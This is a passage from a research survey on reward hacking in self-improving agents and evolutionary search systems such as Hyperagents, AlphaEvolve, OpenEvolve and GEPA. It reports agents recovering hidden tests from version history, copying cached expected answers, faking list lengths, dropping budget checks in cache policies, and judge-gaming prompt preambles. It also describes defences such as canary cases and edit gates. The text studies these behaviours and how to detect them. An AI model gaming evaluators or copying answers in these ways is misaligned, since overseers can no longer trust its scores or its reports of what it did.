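In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more of the agent editable than the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They let it rewrite the step that proposes improvements, which o1 had performed under fixed instructions. Partly for safety, they kept the evaluation outside the agent's control, along with the choice of parents in their main experiments. They ran each method five times and tested the results on held-out tasks, but acknowledge that withholding these tasks does not stop an agent from gaming the training score.

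*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons of attempts across tasks and lineages, whereas earlier systems typically used one agent's attempt at one task. Like scores in a prompt, these comparisons could help the proposer find exploits as well as real improvements. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed evaluator leaves the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* exposed to reward hacking, so it evolves the evaluator along with the agents. A new evaluator must first pass a check against known correct answers.

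Outside researchers Roesner and Kohno (2026) found a flaw in the original evaluator that was unrelated to the tokens. For *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, they reran the public code of both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* with newer models. On Polyglot-style tasks, the code removed the hidden tests and reference solution from the agent's working files but left them in the version history. In some preliminary *Hyperagents* runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the history and recovered both. The *Hyperagents* developers confirmed the flaw and the proposed fix, which was to delete the history.

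Roesner and Kohno suggest that the older models in the published experiments may never have used this leak. If so, the flaw did no harm until someone put a stronger model into the same loop. This exploit is also harder to attribute to chance than node 114, because recovering a solution from old versions takes a deliberate search, and a single agent did it while solving a task, without selection.

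In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to search the code changes from whole, publicly released runs for edits that compromised how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its agents. The model flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of those from *Hyperagents*.

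These figures are not rates of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues' definition ignores both the model's intent and whether the edit helped the agent, so a careless change to a log can count even if it doesn't change the score. In a test with planted edits, the auditor also missed 25% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained 15 independent edits, each as hard to judge as the planted harmless ones, the auditor would wrongly flag at least one about 62% of the time. Most ordinary edits are probably easier to judge, so the audit may well have found real problems, but someone would have to check the individual findings to know how many.

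Selecting agents by score does not always make them more prone to reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tests successive agents from a loop that selected them by a numerical score. The test task, writing GPU kernels, was not part of the selection benchmark. The starting agent hacked the reward in 55% of cases, a later agent in 39%, and an even later one in 32%. An agent designed by people did so in 39%. The experiment does not identify which edits caused the decline. Because it used a different task, it also does not show whether the agents had learned to exploit the evaluator that selected them.

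## AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve: loopholes in mathematics and systems code

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept half of its detector in code that the agents could edit. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, the model may change only the block of code that the user marks, and the evaluator stays fixed. Exploits still appeared, because a fixed evaluator can measure the wrong thing.

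### A marked block and a fixed evaluator

Comments in the user's starting program show where the editable block begins and ends:

```
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def search(best_so_far, seconds=100):
    ...                       # the model may change this
    return construction
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, treats the fixed part of the code as the mathematics of the experiment, because changing the evaluator changes what the experiment means. The model edits a separate block, and those edits change the search strategy. It usually edits by search and replace, quoting a passage of the current code and writing new text that the software swaps in.

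In most of the mathematical work, the block holds a program that searches for an answer rather than the answer itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls this "search mode". Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, starts from the best construction so far and is scored on the best one it finds. One slow call to the model can therefore start a numerical search that takes little compute and covers millions of constructions.

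This gives exploits another way to arise. The program inside the block can often call the scoring function as it searches, and an ordinary numerical optimizer that maximizes this score will run into rounding errors and gaps in the check, even if the model wrote nothing that refers to them.

OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's main pipeline. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with two similar frameworks, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve. OpenEvolve runs the usual loop on several separate populations of programs, called islands, with one model call per iteration. ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that pass a correctness check, but OpenEvolve has no such requirement, so users who want one have to write it into the evaluator.

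### Conditions checked only at sample points

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was a leaky verifier, an evaluator that accepts some invalid constructions. This typically happens when a condition must hold at infinitely many points but the evaluator tests only some of them.

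One of the 67 problems asks for a function that stops being negative as early as possible. Beyond some distance r the function must never drop below zero, and a smaller r is better. (The problem also constrains the function's Fourier transform, which is what makes it hard.) Suppose that the evaluator tests the function only at multiples of 0.1, and that a candidate returns

f(x) = (x − 1) × ((x − 5.05)² − 0.0016).

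This function is negative up to x = 1 and positive after that, except for a shallow dip between 5.01 and 5.09.

| x | f(x) | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | +0.0036 | yes |
| 5.05 | −0.0065 | no |
| 5.10 | +0.0037 | yes |

The evaluator reports r = 1, but the true value is 5.09. Halving the spacing would expose this candidate, because 5.05 would become a test point. However, a narrow enough dip would still fit between the points of any fixed grid.

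Such a dip can easily arise by accident. For this problem, the team had AlphaEvolve search for functions with double roots, where the curve touches zero and turns back up. In the example, (x − 5.05)² alone would have a double root, and subtracting 0.0016 splits it into two ordinary roots with a negative stretch between them. Good candidates therefore barely satisfy the condition, and a small numerical error can make them violate it. If the evaluator misses the dips, the search can use them to reduce r further, so selection will tend to favour functions that have them.

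The first problem the team tried had a similar loophole. It asks for a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift between 0 and 1, relative to the square of its total area. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and scored impossibly well. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, so any higher score had to come from an error in the evaluator. A simple integration rule applies each sampled value to the whole interval around it, so a narrow spike at a sample point counts as a wide block.

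### Repairing the mathematical evaluators

The team says it would now restrict that search to bounded step functions whose steps all have the same fixed width. This makes a grid check exact. As one such function slides past another, their overlap changes linearly between multiples of the step width. The smallest overlap must therefore occur at one of these multiples, and an evaluator can check them all.

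An irregular shape does not prove that a function is an exploit, since this set-up produced valid records on related problems with equally irregular functions. One of them has 50,000 steps and raised a lower bound to 0.961, compared with about 0.902 for the best result from other researchers.

For the problem about negative values, the team tried two evaluators. The fast one, which they call leaky, used floating-point arithmetic and so rounded its numbers. The slower one used exact fractions. With exact fractions, a program can also use Sturm's theorem, a classical method, to count a polynomial's roots in any interval without a grid.

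When exact calculation takes too much computation, an evaluator can still check f reliably on a grid of test points by adding a safety margin. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value and the test points are h apart, every x between them lies within h/2 of a test point, so f(x) is at most Lh/2 below a tested value. The evaluator can therefore guarantee that f is never negative between test points by requiring f to be at least Lh/2 at each one.

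The team used a proof of this general kind for kissing numbers, which count how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The evaluator added up the overlaps. Once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a short argument proved that an exact arrangement existed nearby. In 11 dimensions, this raised the largest known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

It takes less compute to search with a coarse check and repeat the check more finely at the end. The team did this for polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1, measuring their size at points around a circle during the search and at more points afterwards. The finer check works as a held-out test that can reveal an exploit, but only after the search has used its compute on it.

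*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also lists unreliable queries to cheap language models among the loopholes. If part of a score depends on a cheap model's answer, a candidate can gain from the model's mistakes. Model judges in general have this weakness. Finer grids and exact fractions do not fix it. Asking the model several times removes random errors but not consistent ones.

A model that knows how its evaluator works does not always exploit it. In a puzzle about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, the model discussed the evaluator's rounding tolerance in its notes, but the program it wrote pulled every block back by twice that tolerance to make sure the stack would count as stable. A circle-packing program, by contrast, exploits its evaluator's tolerance by adding half of it to every radius.

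### What AlphaEvolve's users found

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 outside mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. One user reported a program that created its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python this takes three lines:

```
class FakeList(list):
    def __len__(self):
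        return 1000
```

If the evaluator uses the answer's reported length as the score, an empty FakeList scores 1,000. An evaluator can avoid this by having the candidate write its answer as plain text and then counting the entries itself.

A false length is much harder to explain as an accident than a dip between grid points, because a list with the wrong length is useless for solving a mathematical problem. But the study quotes only the user's description, and without the code and its lineage, nobody can tell whether the class originally served a more legitimate purpose.

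The AlphaEvolve team had collected known patterns of reward hacking in a prompt, which a critique agent used to check each experiment before it started. The agent caught common evaluator flaws early, and users found that this saved time, but it missed exploits that emerged later, which remained common. One mathematician said that the system had often been cheating when it seemed to be doing well. Google has also published a checklist against reward hacking.

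This is roughly what one would expect from an agent that reads only the set-up. It can recognize a flaw that someone has seen before, but it never sees the candidates that the search produces. The study does not count the flaws the agent caught or missed, and it acknowledges that evidence for such tools is limited.

Users mostly closed loopholes by running the search, inspecting the best candidates, correcting the evaluator and starting again. Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each of three problems. The experiments lasted from a few hours to two days, and he found that several short runs worked better than one long run, partly because they left time to close loopholes.

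Bérczi also used a defence for problems with arbitrary labels. Renumbering a graph's points doesn't change the graph, so a program that depends on the numbering has not solved the problem. Bérczi's evaluators typically scrambled the labels in each test case at random several times and scored the program on its worst result, or something close to it. If a program that depends on the labels has a one in ten chance of passing each scrambled copy, and the chances are independent, its chance of passing five copies is one in 100,000.

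Evaluators of this kind can become so strict that nothing scores. Bérczi therefore gave partial credit for progress, such as each additional valid column in a grid, but kept some conditions absolute. Bérczi found that without partial credit, the search tended to stall or exploit loopholes.

### A load balancer that ignored most of the load

Cheng and colleagues at UC Berkeley ran the three frameworks on ten problems from computer systems research, such as scheduling jobs and routing data. Each run had at most 100 iterations and usually cost less than $30. Evaluators for these problems measure cost or speed in a simulator and must separately check that the program still works correctly.

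One problem concerned mixture-of-experts models, language models that contain many small networks called experts and send each piece of text to only a few of them. Some experts receive more work than others, so the serving software makes extra copies of the busy ones and spreads the copies over many GPUs. Half of a candidate's score was a balance factor, the average load per GPU divided by the load on the busiest one, and the other half rewarded a short running time.

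One candidate scored a high balance factor by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Ignoring experts can raise this factor. For example, if four GPUs carry loads of 10, 6, 4 and 4, the average is 6 and the balance factor is 6/10, or 0.6. If the program counts only one expert and puts a copy on every GPU, the loads are equal and the factor is 1. A real model served this way would have no experts to handle most of its text. Cheng and colleagues fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

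The first evaluator did not include this requirement, probably because it is obvious to anyone who knows what a load balancer is for. Similarly, in a task about improving a team of model agents that write software, some candidates bypassed one stage of the evaluation pipeline and scored well without doing the full task.

### Small edits and full rewrites

A model can return a new version of the whole file instead of making small edits. Cheng and colleagues observed that these full rewrites made reward hacking much more frequent and also harder to notice.

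The first comes from Prism, a problem about placing language models on GPUs with limited memory. A full rewrite in OpenEvolve deleted the variable that held the memory limit. In outline, the program then behaved like this:

```
try:
    if memory_needed > MEMORY_LIMIT:   # this name no longer exists
        reject the placement
except Exception:
    continue                           # carry on as if it fitted
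```

The comparison caused an error, and the program caught it and carried on, so the limit no longer applied. This may well have been an accident, because models often write code that catches every error and can easily leave out a line when they reproduce a whole file.

In the second example, Cloudcast, the task was to copy data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the routes. Because it could rewrite the whole program, it was able to leave some of the data uncopied, which cut the cost by 90%.

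Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and moving to full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that does not need to change. They compare a limit on the number of changed lines to the penalties that keep a model close to its previous version during reinforcement learning. They also argue that small edits would have protected Prism's memory limit, because the limit could have been placed outside the block marked for editing. This protection works only if the software rejects edits outside that block, and another group found that OpenEvolve did not.

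### Cache policies that kept everything

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores some numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache so that it does not have to compute them again. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such policies. The evaluator ran a model with its reduced cache on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks that mostly involve finding information in long texts.

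In a series of four runs, two produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, although the policies were supposed to drop 88% of the cache. The same model with its whole cache scored 95.7. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, checked which tokens the policies had kept, and found that both had kept all of them. The model had made a very small change to one line:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]    # before: the k best tokens
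return np.argpartition(scores, -k)         # after: every token
```

The function argpartition rearranges the whole list of tokens so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and the ending `[-k:]` then selects those k. Without the ending, the line returns every token. The surrounding code did not enforce the policy's budget, and the evaluator did not check the length of the list. The program therefore compressed nothing but scored as if it had compressed the cache almost perfectly.

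After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing ending, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while an existing method, ChunkKV, scored 69.2. The second policy had the highest score in its run, but once a policy keeps every token, the way it ranks them doesn't affect its score, so selection no longer favors good rankings over bad ones.

Under the repaired evaluator, a policy that picks individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number, with no repeats. Any other output counts as invalid, so a program that keeps every token cannot receive a high score.

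The second failure came in a longer experiment, for which Poudel and colleagues had narrowed the editable block to the formula that ranks tokens and placed the selection code outside it. They started three runs of 1,500 iterations, but only one finished. At iteration 1073, its best program ranked tokens by a weighted sum of three measures of attention, which indicate how much the model draws on each token. The program scored 90.70 in the evaluator's second stage. FRC, the policy the team had developed separately, uses the same three measures with different weights and scores about 91.2.

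By iteration 1264, a new program led with a score of 95.61, again the same as with no compression. It was missing the same `[-k:]`, this time from the selection code outside the marked block, and the evaluator had not checked the length of its output.

Poudel and colleagues report the program from iteration 1073 as the result of the run and discard the one from iteration 1264, because the later score measures a full cache, not how well the policy chooses tokens. The choice is sensible, but they had to make it themselves because the loop had replaced the working policy with the exploit. They also point out that a single run cannot show whether the search would find such a policy reliably or only by luck.

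The model could change the selection code because OpenEvolve did not reject edits outside its own markers. The default prompt also did not mention the markers. In the same run, another edit outside the markers reduced a data structure from 22 fields to 5.

These failures weaken the case for small edits as a safeguard. A small edit can still change fixed code unless the software blocks it. Limiting the size of edits doesn't limit the damage either, since the exploit only required deleting five characters. Cheng and colleagues may still be right that full rewrites cause more trouble, because a rewrite gives the model many more chances to leave something out.

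The missing ending looks like a programming slip. It appeared in three separate runs, which is unsurprising because the model makes hundreds of edits to a short program and the slip raises the score almost to its maximum. In the longest run, the model made its edits without writing out any reasoning, so there is probably no record of why it made this one.

Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, chose a different safeguard for their own version of OpenEvolve. They applied it to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. The model writing the programs could edit any part of the training code. At scoring time, the evaluator restored its own data and its own loss function, which measures the trained model's errors, and blocked changes to the rules about which tokens the trained model may look at, so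 candidates gained nothing by changing these parts. The safeguard also rules out legitimate improvements to the loss function, a limitation that Jin and colleagues accept. Their best program finished in 172.68 seconds, compared with the record at the time of 175.2 seconds.

### Valid results from the same loops

AlphaEvolve's results are most reliable where the evaluator can check a construction completely. A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Mathematicians want the square of the set's size, divided by n, to be as small as possible. A short program can list all the differences without rounding, so a false construction cannot pass. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known ratio from 2.6571 to 2.6390, but only after the team gave it code for a classical family of such sets.

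Kakeya sets over finite fields can also be checked exactly. Such a set lies in a space with finitely many points and contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a new general construction in three dimensions. Another Google system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the construction's size with a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, converted the proof into a form a computer could check. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, and the team checked them by hand.

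In systems code, the load-balancing search also produced programs that placed the experts properly. The best one, from ShinkaEvolve, rearranged them in 1.51 milliseconds, while a company's unpublished program took 19.5 milliseconds to reach the same balance.

FRC, the cache policy, scored 84.6 on one model with 88% of the cache removed, 15.4 points above the best existing method that Poudel and colleagues tested. But the evolutionary search contributed little of this directly. The researchers' starting version already scored about 91.2 at a milder setting, and the search added about 0.2 by adjusting the weights. FRC also did worse than an existing method on a long-document comprehension benchmark that the search had not used.

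Searching with a good evaluator can also reveal researchers' mistakes. In one experiment from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the team thought it knew exactly which pairs of constants make an inequality about polynomials true. It used AlphaEvolve to look for polynomials that violate the inequality for each of the other pairs, but for some pairs it found none. The team then noticed that it had overlooked a consequence of requiring the polynomial's roots to add up to zero. It proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

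## Prompt and puzzle search against a model judge

A short program can verify a difference base but can't judge whether a contract review is sound or an explanation makes sense, so developers who want to optimize such work often have a language model score it. They often search over prompts, because rewriting a model's instructions takes fewer resources than retraining the model.

### How a prompt optimizer works

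Suppose that a company uses a model to find illegal clauses in contracts, and that human reviewers have already labelled 50 clauses. A prompt optimizer can use the labels to improve the model's instructions:

1. Run the current prompt on some of the clauses and score the results.
2. Give the failures to a second model, which works out what went wrong.
3. Have that model rewrite the instructions.
4. Score the new prompt, keep the better of the two, and repeat.

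GEPA and MIPROv2 are two current methods for prompt search. Cheng and colleagues used GEPA to evolve programs, but *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method mainly for prompts. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and, in each round, runs one of them on a small batch of training cases. The proposer then rewrites the prompt using the outputs, the scores and any text from the evaluator, such as an error message or a list of failed criteria. If the new prompt beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a validation set. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average score on that set. MIPROv2 searches for instructions and worked examples together.

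Written feedback can reveal much more about an evaluator than a numeric score can. If the feedback is that an answer failed because it lacked a certain term, the obvious revision is to add the term.

GEPA keeps any prompt that has the top score on at least one validation case, unless another prompt matches or beats it on every case. It then picks a prompt to build on at random, favouring those that lead on many cases. On four tasks with a small open model, this raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always building on the prompt with the best average score. The same rule could preserve an exploit, because a prompt that wins a single case through a judge's error can stay in the pool despite a poor average.

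Prompt optimization often produces real gains. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised average test scores on six benchmarks by 12.2 points and MIPROv2 raised them by 5.6. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, though in a single optimization run. Problems like these have known answers, so a wrong answer is unlikely to score. The prompt that scores highest on the validation set can still be worse than the original. With Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2's prompt scored 20.0% on a mathematics competition where the original scored 27.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so luck may explain much of the difference.

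### How model judges err

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimizers in production. Nine of the ten test suites cover legal and commercial documents. In the tenth, a judge rates software from 1 to 5. Each run lasted only about five iterations, so the exploits they found are unlikely to have been rare accidents.

The judges made serious mistakes. One rated a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The program never released the memory it allocated in a busy loop, which would eventually crash it. Another program had working passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. In a contract suite, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause.

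A prompt optimizer is most likely to exploit errors that a judge makes on many cases. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested how often judges accept answers with no content. A recent Qwen model accepted one empty phrase on 1.5% of 471 problems. An instruction to answer every problem with that phrase would score about 1.5%, and almost any honest prompt would beat it. A judge that gives extra credit whenever an answer contains certain words is much easier to exploit, because one line in a prompt can add those words to every answer.

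An exploit can look like a normal answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning easily exploited model judges grading school mathematics, and that the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions.

### A missing rubric, a wrong label and a fixed preamble

One of Wahi's loops optimized a judge, a model that rated software. The loop rewrote the judge's instructions and selected for a small average difference from reference ratings. In an early version, the proposer replaced the entire scoring rubric with the placeholder `[...Core Rubrics...]`. Without criteria, the judge returned prose that lacked the expected ratings. The software that read the ratings could not interpret this output, so it defaulted to a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the prompt.

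A constant rating of 3 can have a lower average error than a useful judge because average error ignores the order of the ratings. Suppose experts rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5 puts them in the right order but has an average error of 1. A constant 3 has an average error of 0.5, although it doesn't distinguish good programs from bad ones.

The proposer probably used the placeholder as an abbreviation, and it may have stood for the unchanged rubric. Models often shorten a long text when they reproduce it. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar omission when a full rewrite dropped a memory limit.

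A wrong label did more harm to the task itself. A program turned human reviewers' comments on contract clauses into labels by searching each record for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. The agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge followed the wrong label and counted the report as a false alarm. To correct this supposed error, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's score rose while its work got worse, which is the sign of over-optimization in Wahi's framework for comparing weights, selection and prompts.

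In the compliance suites, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each violation with a human reviewer's. The judge sometimes failed sound explanations because they lacked a particular phrase. In one case, it failed the agent even though both the agent and the reviewer had rejected a clause that set a revenue target. The agent objected that the contractor could not control revenue, while the reviewer objected that the document was the wrong type of contract.

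The optimizer then added a fixed preamble, full of the judge's preferred terms, to every explanation. This edit raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same. Wahi compares it with earlier experiments in which models refined their own text against a judge.

The preamble was an exploit because it went into every explanation regardless of the clause, but it is hard to say how much of the rise was false. If the judge had been failing sound explanations, the initial 23.1% was too low. Precision in finding defects also does not measure the quality of the explanations. The two percentages probably come from different sets of cases. No compliance suite had more than 19 cases, so within a single suite 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15.

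Wahi writes in one passage that the optimizer observed the judge's sensitivity to keywords, and in another that nothing in the edit history pointed to it. Both could be true. The proposer worked from failed cases and their verdicts, so it could have identified which terms were missing. But an attempt only to make the explanations more uniform could have produced much the same preamble.

The loop kept whatever scored well, so a model could have produced all of these edits without looking for a flaw. A careless abbreviation, a reasonable response to a wrong label and an attempt at standard wording would have been enough.

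### Agents that read the answers

In some early runs, the agents under test had tools for reading files, and their working folders still contained the results of previous evaluations. Agents listed the folder, opened the old results, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it. On the commercial contract suite they scored 47 out of 47. With the files deleted and the tools removed, the same prompt scored 32 out of 47, or 68.1%. Wahi found the same pattern in six suites:

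| Suite | With cached answers | Clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 of 47 | 32 of 47 (68.1%) |
| Scope misclassification | 17 of 17 | 6 of 17 (35.3%) |
| Deliverables language | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 (70.6%) |
| Template completeness | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Co-employment risk | 19 of 19 | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |
| Policy placement | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 (88.9%) |

Some of the gap may come from the missing tools rather than the missing answers. In one tool-free run, four cases timed out because the prompt contained an emphatic instruction to read a reference file that the agent could no longer open. Adding a correction at the end of the relevant section fixed only two. All four passed once the correction was at the top and marked as taking priority.

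Copying the answers did not depend on selection, because an agent could do it within a single case, before the loop had compared any scores. After finding the expected answer in the file, one agent wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." It had first looked in the folder because it found the task ambiguous, which was reasonable. We can tell from the log that the agent knew it was copying the expected answer, but not whether it thought this was forbidden. Roesner and Kohno saw similar behaviour when Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered hidden tests from a project's version history.

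Deleting the placeholder, correcting the label or removing the preamble would have undone the other exploits. Changing the prompt might not have stopped this one, since the agents needed only the files and a way to open them, both of which Wahi removed.

### Canary cases and mechanical gates

A mistake in the commercial contract suite exposed the copying. The expected answer to one case treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest review would reach that conclusion, but the agents passed the case.

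Wahi now plants such cases and calls them canaries. A perfect score triggers an audit for leaked answers before the loop can promote anything. A canary can reveal a leak nobody has thought of, and it requires one extra case per suite. It would not have caught the fixed preamble, which raised the score without making impossible cases pass. An agent that copied every answer except the canary's would also go undetected, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

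The redesigned system also divides the work among four components. Only the Orchestrator can use tools, run tests and apply edits. The Critic diagnoses failures, the Optimizer drafts an edit and the Teacher reviews the draft. These three are language models that exchange text with the Orchestrator and have no access to files.

Before the Teacher sees an edit, ordinary code checks it against fixed rules, and the Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. The edit may add at most one worked example and change at most two instructions, or five if the Critic has asked for a restructuring. It may not tell the agent to open files, search the web or run commands. The edited prompt must still load correctly and ask for the same output format. If the Teacher also approves, the Orchestrator applies the edit, reruns the tests and keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the training cases has not fallen.

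The fixed checks use almost no compute. In one run on a suite of 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million, so it makes sense to reject a bad edit before testing it.

Over about 50 iterations, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
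| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed a canary case | 1 |

Few of these were exploits that the gates stopped. Six edits lowered the pass rate, which is the opposite of reward hacking, and any loop that keeps only improvements would have dropped them. The Teacher had approved all six, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, which shows its limits as a judge. Both edits with too many examples followed the Optimizer's instructions, which allowed three examples while the gate allowed one. Wahi counts the placeholder as a rejection, but also writes that the loop promoted that prompt and that only a human audit caught it. That leaves three edits about tools and one canary as possible exploits that the gates stopped.

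The gates would probably not stop the fixed preamble either. It is short and follows all the rules, and the higher pass rate it produces helps it through the final check. Testing on held-out cases doesn't expose the problem if the same judge scores them, because the preamble raises those scores too. Held-out testing also misses a systematic error in the labels. Someone has to read the outputs or score them differently. Wahi lists the judge's rigidity about wording as a problem with no mechanical solution.

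Held-out cases can still detect a prompt that has memorized its training cases, but most of Wahi's suites were too small for this. The largest had 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. After optimization, its pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result strong enough to support a claim of generalization. But the held-out gain was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case.

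Wahi is the sole author, studied a system built in-house, and cannot release it. All the models came from one family, the suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. The failures came up during other work, so their number doesn't show how common they are. The mechanisms are easy to believe because they are easy to reproduce, for example by building a parser that defaults to 3, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

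### Attempts to improve the judge

A better judge would make some of these safeguards unnecessary. Wahi revised the software-rating judge's prompt over six rounds. The number of exact matches below is calculated from the percentages Wahi reports for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
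| 3 | Limit on the score if memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limit on the score for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The last change kept the rubric and only reversed the order of the output, putting the reasons before the score. A language model writes from beginning to end, so if the score comes first, the model cannot base it on the reasons that follow and may write reasons to justify it. Wahi concludes that changing the structure of the output works where changing the wording of the rubric does not.

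The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The first five rounds differ by at most two matches, and the sixth beats the original by three. Human experts had rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to agree with those experts had rated the other 39, so most of the test measures how well one model agrees with another.

The judge also appeared much better on the cases used to tune it. It matched the human ratings on 12 of the 15 directories (80%). If those 15 are among the 54 cases, of which it matched 28, it matched only 16 of the other 39. The judge may have overfitted the small set, or the model's ratings may be less reliable than the experts'. *When Gradients Collide* (2026) warns that optimized judge prompts inherit biases from the underlying model and the human annotations, and recommends auditing them before sensitive uses such as hiring.

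Some tasks don't need a model judge. *Object Aligner* (2026) describes a fixed procedure that measures how closely a structured output matches a correct one, and uses the result to score prompts in GEPA. Fixed procedures have flaws too. One of Wahi's metrics compared the passage an agent quoted with the passage a reviewer had marked, and required at least half of the different words in the two passages to appear in both. If the reviewer marks 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 18/40, or 45%, and a correct answer fails. An optimizer could raise this score by teaching the agent to quote more boilerplate.

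### Finding exploits by reading the prompt

People can read an optimized prompt, so they have a chance to find an exploit before using the prompt. Biddulph and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* by running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint. In another, a model earned reward by agreeing with the false beliefs of users who tended to trust AI advice. In the third, a model had to build chains of words and criticize its own work. A model grader read the criticism, so admitting a fault could lower the score.

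Most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploit in plain words. Biddulph and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models that exploited the rewards at similar rates, and these models mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning. When another model deleted the lines describing the exploit from the optimized prompts, exploitation fell and performance on the real task generally improved. In a few cases, the remaining instructions still indirectly caused some exploitation.

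In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so some strategies may be hard to put into words. A prompt also doesn't have to mention an exploit that the model already uses without instruction. Wahi's agents could have copied cached answers under an ordinary prompt, and reading that prompt would not have revealed the copying.

### ACES: puzzles with false labels

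A model judge can also decide where a candidate belongs in the archive. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a loop that writes Python puzzles. Its archive has a cell for each of about 21,700 combinations of programming skills, such as recursion and hashing. The loop picks a combination, shows a model three puzzles from the nearest filled cells and asks for harder puzzles that require the chosen skills. Another model tries to solve each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards any puzzle that the solver never solves and rates the rest by how often it fails. A labelling model then lists the skills that each remaining puzzle requires, and ACES places the puzzle in the matching cell.

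In preliminary experiments with ACES, the generator often wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, whether or not the puzzles needed them. The labeller accepted the descriptions and assigned the puzzles to rare combinations of skills. ACES then used these puzzles as examples when generating new ones, and the misleading descriptions spread.

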